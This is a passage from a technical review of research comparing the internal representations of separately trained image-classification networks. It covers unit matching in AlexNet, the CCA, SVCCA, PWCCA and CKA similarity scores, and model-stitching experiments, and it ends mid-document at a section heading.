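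These predictions can be judged against a map that predicted zero for every activation, which should have an error of about 0.5. Li and colleagues trained the maps with Caffe, a software library for neural networks. According to the documentation for Caffe's *Euclidean Loss Layer*, its squared error includes a factor of one half, and the rescaling makes the squared activations for each image add up to about 1. Li and colleagues don't give this baseline, but their results are consistent with it. With the strongest penalty, which should remove nearly all the weights, every layer's error is between 0.477 and 0.517.

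Relative to a baseline error of 0.5, the sparse conv1 map's error of 0.235 means that it explains about 53% of the variance in Net2's units. The sparse conv2 map explains only about 22%. It uses an average of 2.5 units to predict each conv2 unit and does almost as well as the dense map, but neither map predicts conv2 units well.

Even the dense map leaves about a third of the variance in conv1 unexplained, possibly in part because Li and colleagues took activations after the ReLU. Lenc and Vedaldi took them before it, where exact linear reconstruction was possible at conv1, but this is not guaranteed after the ReLU.

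Li and colleagues didn't test whether Net2 could classify images using the predicted activations. Csiszárik and colleagues later tried this with sparse maps between other convolutional networks. When they fitted the maps by direct matching, the stitched network's accuracy dropped sharply once 80 to 90% of a map's weights were zero. In Li and colleagues' maps, about 95% of the weights are zero for conv1 and about 99% for conv2. The threshold may be different for their networks, but it's risky to assume that a few units contain everything the next layer needs.

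### The failed maps for deeper layers

Without a penalty, the errors for conv1 to conv5 are 0.170, 0.372, 0.434, 0.478 and 0.484. The last two are barely better than predicting nothing. Li and colleagues say that the maps for conv3 to conv5 performed poorly "for reasons we do not yet fully understand", and left those layers out of the rest of the sparse analysis. They suggest that the representations may really be different, or that training may have failed to find the best map.

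Their own matching results favour the second explanation. A partner with correlation r can by itself account for a fraction r² of a unit's variance. Every channel has the same variance after rescaling, so the one-to-one pairs in a layer must together account for a fraction of the variance at least as large as the square of their average correlation. The unrestricted map should do at least as well, because it could use the same pairs with suitable weights. The next table compares the two, using the baseline of 0.5.

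| Layer | Variance explained by the unpenalised map | Minimum explained by one-to-one pairs |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 66% | 44% |
| conv2 | 26% | 26% |
| conv3 | 13% | 20% |
| conv4 | 4% | 12% |
| conv5 | 3% | 15% |

From conv3 onwards, a map that could combine hundreds of units did worse than matching each unit to a single partner, which shouldn't be possible if the map is close to the best one. The errors in the penalty table also suggest that the unpenalised maps weren't close to the best ones. A small penalty of 0.0001 reduced the error in every layer, although a penalty can't improve the fit to the training data once the unpenalised map has reached its minimum error. The penalty could help on new images by preventing overfitting, but the maps have at most 147,000 weights and the training set contains over a million images, so overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason the unpenalised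 maps did worse.

Csiszárik and colleagues attribute the trouble to poor local minima, and in 2021 they avoided it by starting from the least-squares solution. But squared error with a linear map has no local minima worse than the best solution. Slow convergence is a more likely cause, since Li and colleagues report the errors after only 4,500 training steps.

The error of 0.478 at conv4 is therefore very weak evidence about whether two networks share a representation there. It doesn't contradict Lenc and Vedaldi, who stitched networks together at conv4 with a penalty of only a few percentage points when both had trained on ImageNet. But they trained their maps for a different objective, getting the right label, so their results can't show what a properly trained mapping layer would have achieved. The mapping layer's failure doesn't affect the poor unit matches at conv4, which don't depend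 on it.

### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used these results to address an old question about how networks store information. In a local code, each unit stands for something by itself. Li and colleagues introduced their 2016 conference talk with the extreme case, the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In a fully distributed code, information is spread over many units, and no single unit needs to mean anything by itself.

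Li and colleagues reasoned that if separately trained networks keep producing the same unit, that particular direction in the activations must matter. A close one-to-one match is therefore evidence of a local code. If a unit has no single counterpart but a few units together predict it well, that suggests a slightly distributed code. If predicting it took a dense combination of the whole layer, the code would be fully distributed. By this standard, conv1 and conv2 have a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes.

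The categories depend on how large a weight must be to count. In one of Li and colleagues' conv1 examples, three units in Net1 predict a unit in Net2, but the weights in their released code are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.01, so the third unit contributes almost nothing. The conv2 map also explains so little of the variance that much of the representation in conv2 could be more distributed than an average of 2.5 units suggests.

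More recent evidence supports the link between local codes and matching. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) measured how selective each unit's responses were in four ImageNet-trained networks, along with the unit's highest correlation with any unit in another network. In all twelve directed comparisons, more selective units tended to have closer counterparts. The four networks included convolutional networks and transformers, so the pattern isn't specific to AlexNet.

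### Shared subspaces, different basis vectors

The best-known conclusion of Li and colleagues is that units span low-dimensional subspaces that several networks share, even though the networks don't share the specific basis vectors, which are the individual units. A subspace here is the set of all patterns that can be made from weighted sums of the activations of a group of units.

Suppose Net1 has two uncorrelated units u and v with equal variance, while Net2 has (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. A linear map converts either pair exactly into the other, so they contain the same information. Yet no unit in Net1 has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in Net2. If four units mix equally in this way, the highest correlation is 0.5, and with sixteen it is 0.25. So 92% of the units in conv4 could lack a partner with a correlation above 0.5 even if the two networks shared every subspace.

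To look for groups, Li and colleagues applied a clustering algorithm to the sparse conv1 map. The algorithm first joins the two units with the largest prediction weight between them, then repeatedly joins the most strongly connected units or groups until one group is left. Most of the first pairs contained one unit from each network. The next levels contained small mixed groups, including two in which four units from Net1 and four from Net2 appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace.

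A second method, spectral clustering, groups units by their correlations instead of by the weights of the map, so Li and colleagues could apply it to all five convolutional layers. In conv2 it grouped four units from Net1 with three from Net2, all of which respond to green objects. This is the kind of unequal split they had suggested in their example about faces. Some clusters contained units from only one network. But correlation shows only that units respond to similar things. Showing that two groups span the same subspace also requires predicting each group from the other, which Li and colleagues did with some success only for conv1 and conv2.

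Their four conclusions therefore rest on different amounts of evidence. They matched units in all five convolutional layers to show that some features recur and others don't, but did so for only one pair of networks. Mean activations are distributed similarly in all four networks at every layer they plotted. The conclusion that the networks mix local and slightly distributed codes applies only to conv1 and conv2, a restriction they state in the main text but omit from their list of conclusions. The evidence for shared subspaces also comes mainly from those two layers, and they extrapolated the claim to conv3, conv4 and conv5.

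In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested the claim more strictly. They call the earlier approach "somewhat heuristic", although John Hopcroft was an author of both papers. They define a match as a group X of units in one network and a group Y in the other such that linear combinations of Y reproduce every unit in X to within a relative error ε, and vice versa. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and repeatedly removes any that the other side can't reproduce accurately enough, until no more need to be removed.

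Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG and ResNet classifiers trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers very few units remained, and in the deeper networks almost none did. More remained near the input and, in the more accurate networks, near the output. Even there, they found hardly any small groups that matched on their own. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' report of small shared subspaces in conv1.

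The conflict is partly about how accurate a match has to be. With ε = 0.3, for example, the other network must account for at least 91% of a unit's squared activations, far more than the 53% that the sparse conv1 map explained. The algorithm also removes units that fail, which leaves fewer units to reproduce the others and can cause more of them to fail. Wang and colleagues' results are strong evidence against small subspaces that match almost exactly, but two networks could fail their test and still have a good deal in common.

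## 2017-2021: similarity scores and what they said about each layer

Lenc and Vedaldi had to train a new stitching layer for every pair of layers they compared, and Li and colleagues a new mapping layer. Training takes time and can fail to find a good map, as it probably did for Li and colleagues' deeper layers. From 2017, several groups turned to scores calculated from two tables of activations with a fixed formula. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted to compare every layer at many points during training with every layer of the finished network. Training a separate map for each comparison would have taken a great deal of computation.

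A similarity score is calculated with a formula, so comparing two layers this way involves no training that could go wrong. But each formula leaves out some differences between layers and counts others, and the scores often disagree about which layers are most alike.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. Take the activation tables X and Y of two layers for the same n inputs, and subtract each column's mean. A weighted sum of the first layer's units, Xw, gives one number per input, and so does a weighted sum of the second layer's units, Ys. CCA looks for the weights w and s that make these two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

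ρ = wᵀΣ_XY s / √(wᵀΣ_XX w · sᵀΣ_YY s)

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariances within each layer, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between them.

The next step, called whitening, rescales each layer so that all its directions have a variance of 1 and none of them correlate. In symbols, w = Σ_XX^(−1/2) u and s = Σ_YY^(−1/2) v. The denominator then reduces to the lengths of u and v, and the task is to find the unit vectors that maximise uᵀMv, where

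M = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2).

The largest singular value of M is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Each later one is the highest correlation between two new weighted sums that don't correlate with any earlier pair, and the series ends when the smaller layer has no directions left. To get a single score, researchers usually average the canonical correlations or, as Klabunde and colleagues note, their squares.

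Applying an invertible linear map to either layer leaves the CCA score unchanged, because whitening removes all differences in scale between directions. Although CCA involves no training, it fits weights to the sampled inputs, so chance correlations raise the score. Two unrelated layers of 500 units have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.05 when measured on 10,000 inputs and about 0.25 on 2,000.

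### SVCCA and PWCCA

A plain average of the CCA correlations gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. To fix this, Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which keeps just enough of each layer's highest-variance directions to account for 99% of the total variance. It then applies CCA to those directions and averages the correlations.

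Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with a weighted average. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its own final form kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off, and they took those directions to be noise. Their score, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), is

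Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found by CCA in one of the layers, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the list of activations of that layer's unit j. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of the units' activity. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues later showed that squaring the correlations and the products inside αᵢ turns PWCCA into the R² of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the weighted layer from the other one.

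### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers' treatment of inputs instead of looking for matching directions. The table XXᵀ has one row and one column for each input, and each entry is the dot product of the activations for two inputs. YYᵀ has the same size even if the second layer has a different number of units, so the two tables can be compared entry by entry. Multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖², which is also the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives linear CKA:

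CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Centred* refers to subtracting the means, and a *kernel* is the function that measures how similar two inputs are, which in the linear version is the dot product. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and counts CKA among the most widely used measures in the field.

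CKA stays the same when a layer is rotated, because rotation preserves dot products, and when it is scaled uniformly, because the scale factor cancels. It does change when one direction is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles the average squared canonical correlation, except that it compares the two layers' principal components and weights each comparison by the variances of the two components.

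### A case where CCA and CKA disagree

Take three patterns of activation over four inputs, none of which correlate with one another:

p = (1, 1, −1, −1), q = (1, −1, 1, −1), r = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose layer A has the units 10p and q, layer B has p and 10q, and layer C has 10p and r. A and B contain the same information, since dividing A's first unit by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives B. A and C share their large unit, but their small units are unrelated.

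| Score | What it ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling; other invertible linear maps only if it keeps the same directions | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

For A and B, CKA is (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²), or about 0.02. SVCCA discards q from A and p from B because the large unit holds just over 99% of each layer's variance. The remaining units, p in A and q in B, have nothing in common, so SVCCA gives zero.

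CCA therefore rates A and B as identical and A and C as half alike, while CKA rates A and C as almost identical and A and B as almost unrelated. Neither score is wrong in general, because the small unit's importance depends on the next layer's weights, which can't be determined from the activations alone. The unit matters a great deal if the next layer multiplies q by a large weight, and not at all if that weight is zero.

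### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA mainly to follow single networks through training. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with its final form. Layers closer to the input settled earlier, except for the very top layers. They then froze the layers one after another from the bottom up during training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images slightly.

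This order doesn't establish that separate networks converge, since a layer could settle early into a form that no other network shares. In a more direct test, Raghu and colleagues trained two copies of the convolutional network from different starting weights, used SVCCA to find the directions that corresponding layers shared, and restricted a layer's output to the most strongly shared ones. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, 25 of these directions were enough to keep accuracy nearly the same, without retraining. Reaching that accuracy by keeping randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, took far more than 25 units.

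The comparison would have been more informative if it had included the 25 directions of greatest variance in a single network as another baseline. These directions might have done as well, and finding them doesn't require a second network.

Each shared direction was also spread over several units. Even the 100 units most closely tied to the best 20 directions supported lower accuracy than those 20 directions did, so each direction must involve at least five units on average. This fits Li and colleagues' view that networks share subspaces more than they share individual units.

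### Networks that generalise, and wider ones, agree more

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks agree because they have learned something true about the images. They trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with the same randomly shuffled labels. The second group could only memorise the labels, but both groups reached almost zero training error.

In the early layers, PWCCA similarity was the same among the networks trained with correct labels as among the memorising networks. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the networks with correct labels. Similarity in the early layers therefore requires images but not meaningful labels, while similarity in the later layers depends on having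 a real pattern to learn. The later layers of the networks with correct labels were still far from identical.

Wider networks also learned more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues varied the number of filters from a quarter of the standard number to seven times as many. The distance between trained networks, defined as 1 minus PWCCA, fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Between untrained networks it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. The distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, and they suggested that it might predict accuracy without any test data. But greater width could have increased both accuracy and similarity without either affecting the other.

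The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, also mattered. Among 200 networks of one design, the eighth layers fell into five distinct clusters that corresponded to the networks' learning rates. Many networks in different clusters were about equally accurate.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of the similarity scores. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, the layer in network B most similar to network A's third layer should be B's third layer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score identified the right layer. They repeated the test with ten transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. The transformer column below uses activations taken after each sublayer has added its output to the residual stream.

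| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression (R²) | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a nonlinear kernel | 99.1% | 98.1% |

The convolutional results made CKA the standard choice. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. PWCCA did no better, and mean CCA did much worse, which suggests that mean CCA systematically favoured the wrong layers. The number of units is a likely cause. To compare layers whose grids differ in size, researchers count every position in every channel as a separate unit, which gives the first layer of these networks 16,384 units. Over the 50,000 training images, a layer of that size would by chance alone have an average squared canonical correlation of about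 0.33 with an unrelated smaller layer.

The transformer results fit this explanation, because all the sublayers have the same width and the CCA scores do well. Linear CKA does worse on transformers than mean CCA or PWCCA, so its near-perfect result doesn't carry over to every architecture. CKA with a nonlinear kernel does well on both architectures.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem, because the true counterpart only has to score higher than the other layers, for example 0.4 when all the others get 0.3. The test also assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar, which is plausible but is part of what researchers wanted to find out.

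Using linear CKA, Kornblith and colleagues confirmed that wider networks learn more similar representations, and found that early layers become nearly fully similar at smaller widths than later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, had similar early layers but different later ones, much as Lenc and Vedaldi had found with ImageNet and Places. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, only the directions with the most variance matched well. The 64-unit layer just before the output had about ten such directions, one for each category.

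### Why subspace matching found so little agreement

Wang and colleagues had reported almost no matching subspaces in most convolutional layers a year earlier, and they wondered whether networks really learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong measure. The example with layers A, B and C helps explain why their results differ from Kornblith and colleagues'. Subspace matching sets the permitted error relative to each unit's own size, so low-variance units count as much as high-variance ones. A and B match completely under subspace matching. In A and C, only the high-variance half of the units match, yet CKA is almost 1.

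If networks share a few strong directions and differ in many weak ones, as Kornblith and colleagues found, CKA will be high but few units will pass Wang and colleagues' test, so the two sets of results are compatible. Wang and colleagues also found some matching between untrained networks, which they attribute to starting weights drawn from the same distribution, so a match does not always mean that two networks have learned the same thing.

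### Differences from the random seed alone

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, approached the question from neuroscience, where researchers often compare a single trained network with brain recordings. They trained ten copies of each design on the same images in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures how far apart a layer places each pair of 1,000 test images, giving 499,500 distances. Their consistency score is the squared correlation between two networks' lists of distances. The method is close to CKA, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that the two are equivalent under certain conditions.

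Consistency in All-CNN-C, a network of nine convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, fell with depth to 44% in the last layer. In a similar network with seven layers, it fell to 71%. The drop was about as large as when Mehrer and colleagues trained networks on entirely separate sets of images from the same categories. The 44% figure is low partly because of the choice of measure. Consistency is a squared correlation, so 44% corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.66. The last layer's consistency was 74% with Euclidean distances instead of correlation distances.

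The networks differed mainly in how they arranged images within each category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between those averages, consistency in All-CNN-C's last layer was 88%. Two networks may both place cats closer to dogs than to lorries but differ in which cats they place close together. Training for classification rewards separating the categories and puts little constraint on the arrangement within each one. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, raised consistency for individual images from 44% to about 65% at the best setting.

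Mehrer and colleagues also found that consistency in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the training data and then declined as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, found that more accurate networks were more alike, but they compared finished networks of different widths, while Mehrer and colleagues followed networks of one width over time. Accuracy alone evidently does not reliably predict how similar networks' representations are.

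### Very wide and very deep networks

The finding that wider networks agree more also has a limit. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with up to 164 layers or up to ten times the usual width, using ten seeds for each design. In the large networks, CKA showed long runs of consecutive layers that were almost identical, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Nguyen and colleagues call this block structure. It also appeared in smaller networks trained on less data, so it depends on the network's size relative to its data.

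In small networks without blocks, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. In large networks, the layers outside the blocks were still somewhat similar, but the blocks were very different in each network.

The blocks came from a single direction that held most of the variance and passed almost unchanged from layer to layer. When one direction dominates each of two layers, CKA depends almost entirely on whether those two directions agree. Suppose two layers share 99 directions of equal variance, and each also has one direction of its own with 100 times that variance. Mean CCA is 0.99, but CKA is only about 0.01. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant direction, the blocks almost disappeared from the comparisons within each network. They also found that deleting some of the layers in a block had little effect on accuracy.

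Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to a small group of images with similar simple statistics. These images can vary with the seed. Two blocks with a low CKA score may therefore differ mostly in their response to a few unusual images. Mutual k-NN, which later studies of language models use, gives every input equal weight.

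This may be why Nguyen and colleagues' result differs from the earlier results on width. Kornblith and colleagues ran their width experiments on plain networks with only eight convolutional layers, which may not have developed such dominant directions. Nobody had tested the same very wide networks with both CKA and PWCCA, so it remains uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from the score.

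### What the scores add about middle layers

The next table compares networks that differ only in their starting weights or other random choices in training.

| Study | Networks | Score | Most alike | Least alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | SVCCA | First and last layers | Middle layers |
| Morcos and colleagues | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | PWCCA | Early layers and output | Later layers, before a recovery in the last two |
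| Kornblith and colleagues | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | CKA | Early layers | Later layers |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG and ResNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Subspace matching | Near the input, sometimes near the output | Most convolutional layers |
| Mehrer and colleagues | All-CNN-C, CIFAR-10 | Consistency | First layer | Last layer |
| Mehrer and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet | Consistency | Early layers | fc6 (62%), before a rise to 84% in the layer before the output |
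| Nguyen and colleagues | Very wide or deep ResNets, CIFAR-10 | CKA | Layers outside the blocks | Blocks, mostly in the last two stages |

None of these studies found the strongest agreement in the middle layers. They support the founding papers' findings about the early layers, some with far more networks. Li and colleagues measured how agreement changed with depth in one pair of networks, while Mehrer and colleagues compared 45 pairs for each design.

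The studies disagree about what happens near the output. Wang and colleagues argue that any recovery in similarity there simply follows from accuracy, because two networks that give the same correct answers must have similar outputs, and the layers just below have to support those outputs. The VGG16 networks they trained on ImageNet were less accurate and showed no such recovery. All-CNN-C is harder to explain this way, since it was accurate and its last layer was still the least consistent. But that layer represented categories consistently across networks, even though it did not do so for individual images, and a classifier mostly needs agreement on categories.

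Raghu and colleagues say their result supports Li and colleagues, who also described the first and last layers as the most alike. But Li and colleagues' own figures for conv5 don't support that description. The stronger recovery in later studies comes mostly from fully connected and output layers, which Li and colleagues didn't report on. Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNets are the closest comparison, and their similarity was lowest at fc6, two layers after conv4.

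How similarity scores change with depth also depends on more than agreement between networks. Wang and colleagues point out that filters near the input have few parameters and can produce only a limited range of patterns, so high scores are easier to reach there. In deeper layers, CKA can fall because a few directions account for more of the variance, even if the two networks still share most of the other directions. Stitching experiments in 2021 confirmed that CKA can drop while accuracy holds steady.

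## 2021: stitching shows near-interchangeable layers throughout a network

In 2021, two groups independently returned to stitching because similarity scores can't show whether one network could use another's activations. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that differed in their starting weights, training method, labels, amount of data or width. Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer while recording the similarity scores. Both groups found that networks of the same design were close to interchangeable at nearly every depth, including the deep layers where Li and colleagues had found few matching units.

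### Defining the stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internals that are incompatible with any other run's. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks have roughly the same internals, and better networks have better versions of them. If the second scenario is right, the lower layers of one good network should work in another, and the lower layers of a better network should improve a worse one.

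To test this, they defined the stitching penalty formally. Let A be the receiver, A_{>ℓ} the part of it above layer ℓ, and r the representation that replaces its first ℓ layers. If 𝒮 is the set of permitted stitching layers and L is the error on the task, then

L_ℓ(r; A) = inf_{s ∈ 𝒮} L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r)

is the lowest error that any permitted stitching layer can achieve. The penalty is L_ℓ(r; A) − L(A). If it is zero or negative, r is at least as good for this purpose as A's own first ℓ layers. In practice, Bansal and colleagues trained s by gradient descent on the training images and measured the error on test images.

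For convolutional networks, their stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, like Lenc and Vedaldi's, which mixes channels separately at each grid position. They added batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, before and after it. This makes training easier but doesn't increase the range of functions the layer can represent. Using larger filters, from 3×3 to 9×9, barely changed the error. Their vision transformer treats small patches of an image as tokens, so they applied the same 768×768 matrix to each token separately.

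Neither kind of stitching layer can move information between positions, which makes stitching stricter than CKA in one respect. Shuffling the grid positions the same way for every image is a kind of rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged. But it destroys the spatial layout that the next convolution relies on, and a 1×1 convolution can't restore that layout.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

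Bansal and colleagues trained two copies of each of six designs from different starting weights. Five were convolutional: a ResNet-18, half-width and double-width versions of it, a ResNet-164, and a plain five-layer network. They trained these on CIFAR-10 and the sixth, a vision transformer, on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The stitched networks' errors on CIFAR-10 were at most about 3 percentage points higher than those of the intact networks, whichever layer the copies were joined at. Stitching networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

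A three-point loss is small but not trivial on CIFAR-10, where, for example, the standard ResNet-20 networks of Csiszárik and colleagues have an average error of only about 8%.

Bansal and colleagues call two networks stitching-connected if, at every depth, the first layers of one can replace those of the other while the error stays low. For networks A and B with L layers, let S_i consist of B's first i layers, a stitching layer and the rest of A. Then S_0 is A, S_L is B, and if A and B are stitching-connected, the networks in between should work about as well. In a plain convolutional network, the stitching layer can be combined with the next layer's weights, so every S_i has the same architecture as A and B. In a ResNet this isn't exact, because a shortcut that copies its input has no weights to adjust.

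They conjecture that almost all the solutions that ordinary training finds, for a given design and source of data, are stitching-connected. The networks have far more parameters than they need, and many different parameter values fit the training data perfectly, so the conjecture implies that training strongly favours solutions with compatible internal representations. The direct evidence is one pair of networks for each design, which is weak support for a claim about almost all solutions, though the designs vary a good deal.

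The ResNet-164 result is particularly informative because Nguyen and colleagues had found that very deep ResNets contain long blocks of layers with low CKA between networks trained from different seeds. Bansal and colleagues note that CKA between two such networks can be close to zero. If these layers are still interchangeable, the upper layers must hardly use the differences that lower the score.

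For example, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer of 512 uncorrelated units, all with the same variance, gives a layer whose CKA with the original is √(512/1,512), or about 0.58. A stitching layer can still recover the original exactly by giving the noise units weights of zero.

### The untrained-network control

To check whether a stitching layer could make any sender work, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. The penalty was low for early layers and high for later ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CKA between the untrained and trained networks followed the same pattern.

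So a stitch near the input can succeed even if the sender has learned nothing. This weakens the evidence from conv1 in the original AlexNet experiment. The deep layers provide better evidence, because a trained sender works there and an untrained one doesn't. But the control doesn't show what the trained sender must have learned. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched even clustered random noise into trained classifiers.

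The control also shows why the map has to be simple. In another test, Bansal and colleagues froze the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and retrained everything above them. Such fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, because the retrained layers can compensate for almost anything below them.

### Other training methods and poorer labels

Self-supervised methods learn image representations without labels. Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with three such methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, into a ResNet-50 trained with labels. With a linear classifier added on top, the SwAV and DINO networks are about 75% accurate, roughly the same as the supervised network, and the SimCLR network is 68.8% accurate. Bansal and colleagues report stitching penalties of up to 5%.

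They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and SimCLR, which trains without labels, stitching in both directions. The largest penalty was 3%, within the range for two supervised networks with different seeds. However, CKA was lower for this pair than for two supervised networks, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

Poorer labels had a larger effect, but mostly in the upper half of the network. Bansal and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 only to separate animals from objects, and others on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced by random ones. They stitched the lower layers of each into a network trained on the normal labels. The first half of the layers worked as well as the receiving network's own, except when they came from the network trained on entirely random labels.

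As in the AlexNet experiment with a sender trained on MIT Places, the penalty grows with depth when the sender has learned a different task from the receiver's. When both networks had learned the same task with the same labels, Bansal and colleagues found small penalties at every depth.

### Better layers improve weaker networks

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score such as CKA can't do. Bansal and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the 10,000-image network as the receiver. Stitching in lower layers from the 25,000-image network reduced the receiver's error. This wasn't guaranteed, since a network trained on more data could have learned features that the receiver's upper layers couldn't use.

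Training the sender on less data hurt performance most in the middle of the network. All three senders did about equally well at the first few layers, but performance in the middle layers fell quickly as the amount of data shrank. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the middle layers need the most data. They then trained a network on 5,000 images, froze the layers at both ends, about half of the total, and retrained the middle on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 or 3 percentage points of a normally trained network's.

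Training time and width gave similar results. Layers from a network fully trained for 160 passes through the data improved a copy of that network saved after pass 80. The early layers reached their final quality sooner than the later ones. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

Csiszárik and colleagues asked how much the result depends on how the map is fitted. For direct matching, they used the least-squares map between the two networks' activations. For task-loss matching, they trained the map so that the stitched network's outputs agreed with the intact receiver's. Training on the true labels instead led to the same main conclusions. They report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

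The experiments used three convolutional designs, each trained more than once from different starting weights. Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer network, and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 images. Inception V1 predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Task-loss matching was almost perfect at most layers of ResNet-20 and worked throughout Tiny-10. Direct matching did clearly worse and failed badly at several layers, but it worked fairly well at almost every layer of Tiny-10 and at some middle layers of ResNet-20.

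The Inception results look better than they are because many of the attributes are rare or very common, so always giving the more common answer achieves a relative accuracy of 87.63%. The next table rescales the published figures so that 0% matches this baseline and 100% matches the intact receiver. The layers run from 3a, the earliest shown, to 5b, the last.

| Layer | CelebA sender, direct | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct | ImageNet sender, task loss |
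|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 96% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 3b | 90% | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| 4a | 95% | 99% | 82% | 95% |
| 4d | 90% | 99% | 47% | 87% |
| 5b | 99% | 101% | 64% | 76% |

For two networks trained on CelebA, task-loss matching gives nearly the same result at every depth, while direct matching gives worse results at layers 3b and 4d and recovers by 5b. The same two networks can therefore appear to align about equally well throughout or worst in the middle, depending on how the map was fitted. When the sender is trained on ImageNet instead, the task-loss result falls steadily with depth.

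The worst task-loss result in all these experiments was a relative accuracy of 80%, after ResNet-20's first convolution. In AlexNet, by contrast, the first layer was the easiest to replace. One possible reason is that ResNet-20 has only 16 channels at that layer, compared with AlexNet's 96. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the 27 numbers in a patch (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), so 16 filters must discard some of the patch's information, and two networks may discard different parts. A network twice as wide has 32 filters, which can preserve all 27 numbers. If they do, an exact affine map exists whatever the filters have learned.

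Csiszárik and colleagues found that relative accuracy rises with width in ResNet-20 networks up to four times the standard width. This agrees, at least over this range, with the earlier finding from PWCCA and CKA that wider networks are more alike.

### Why the closest copy may not be the best substitute

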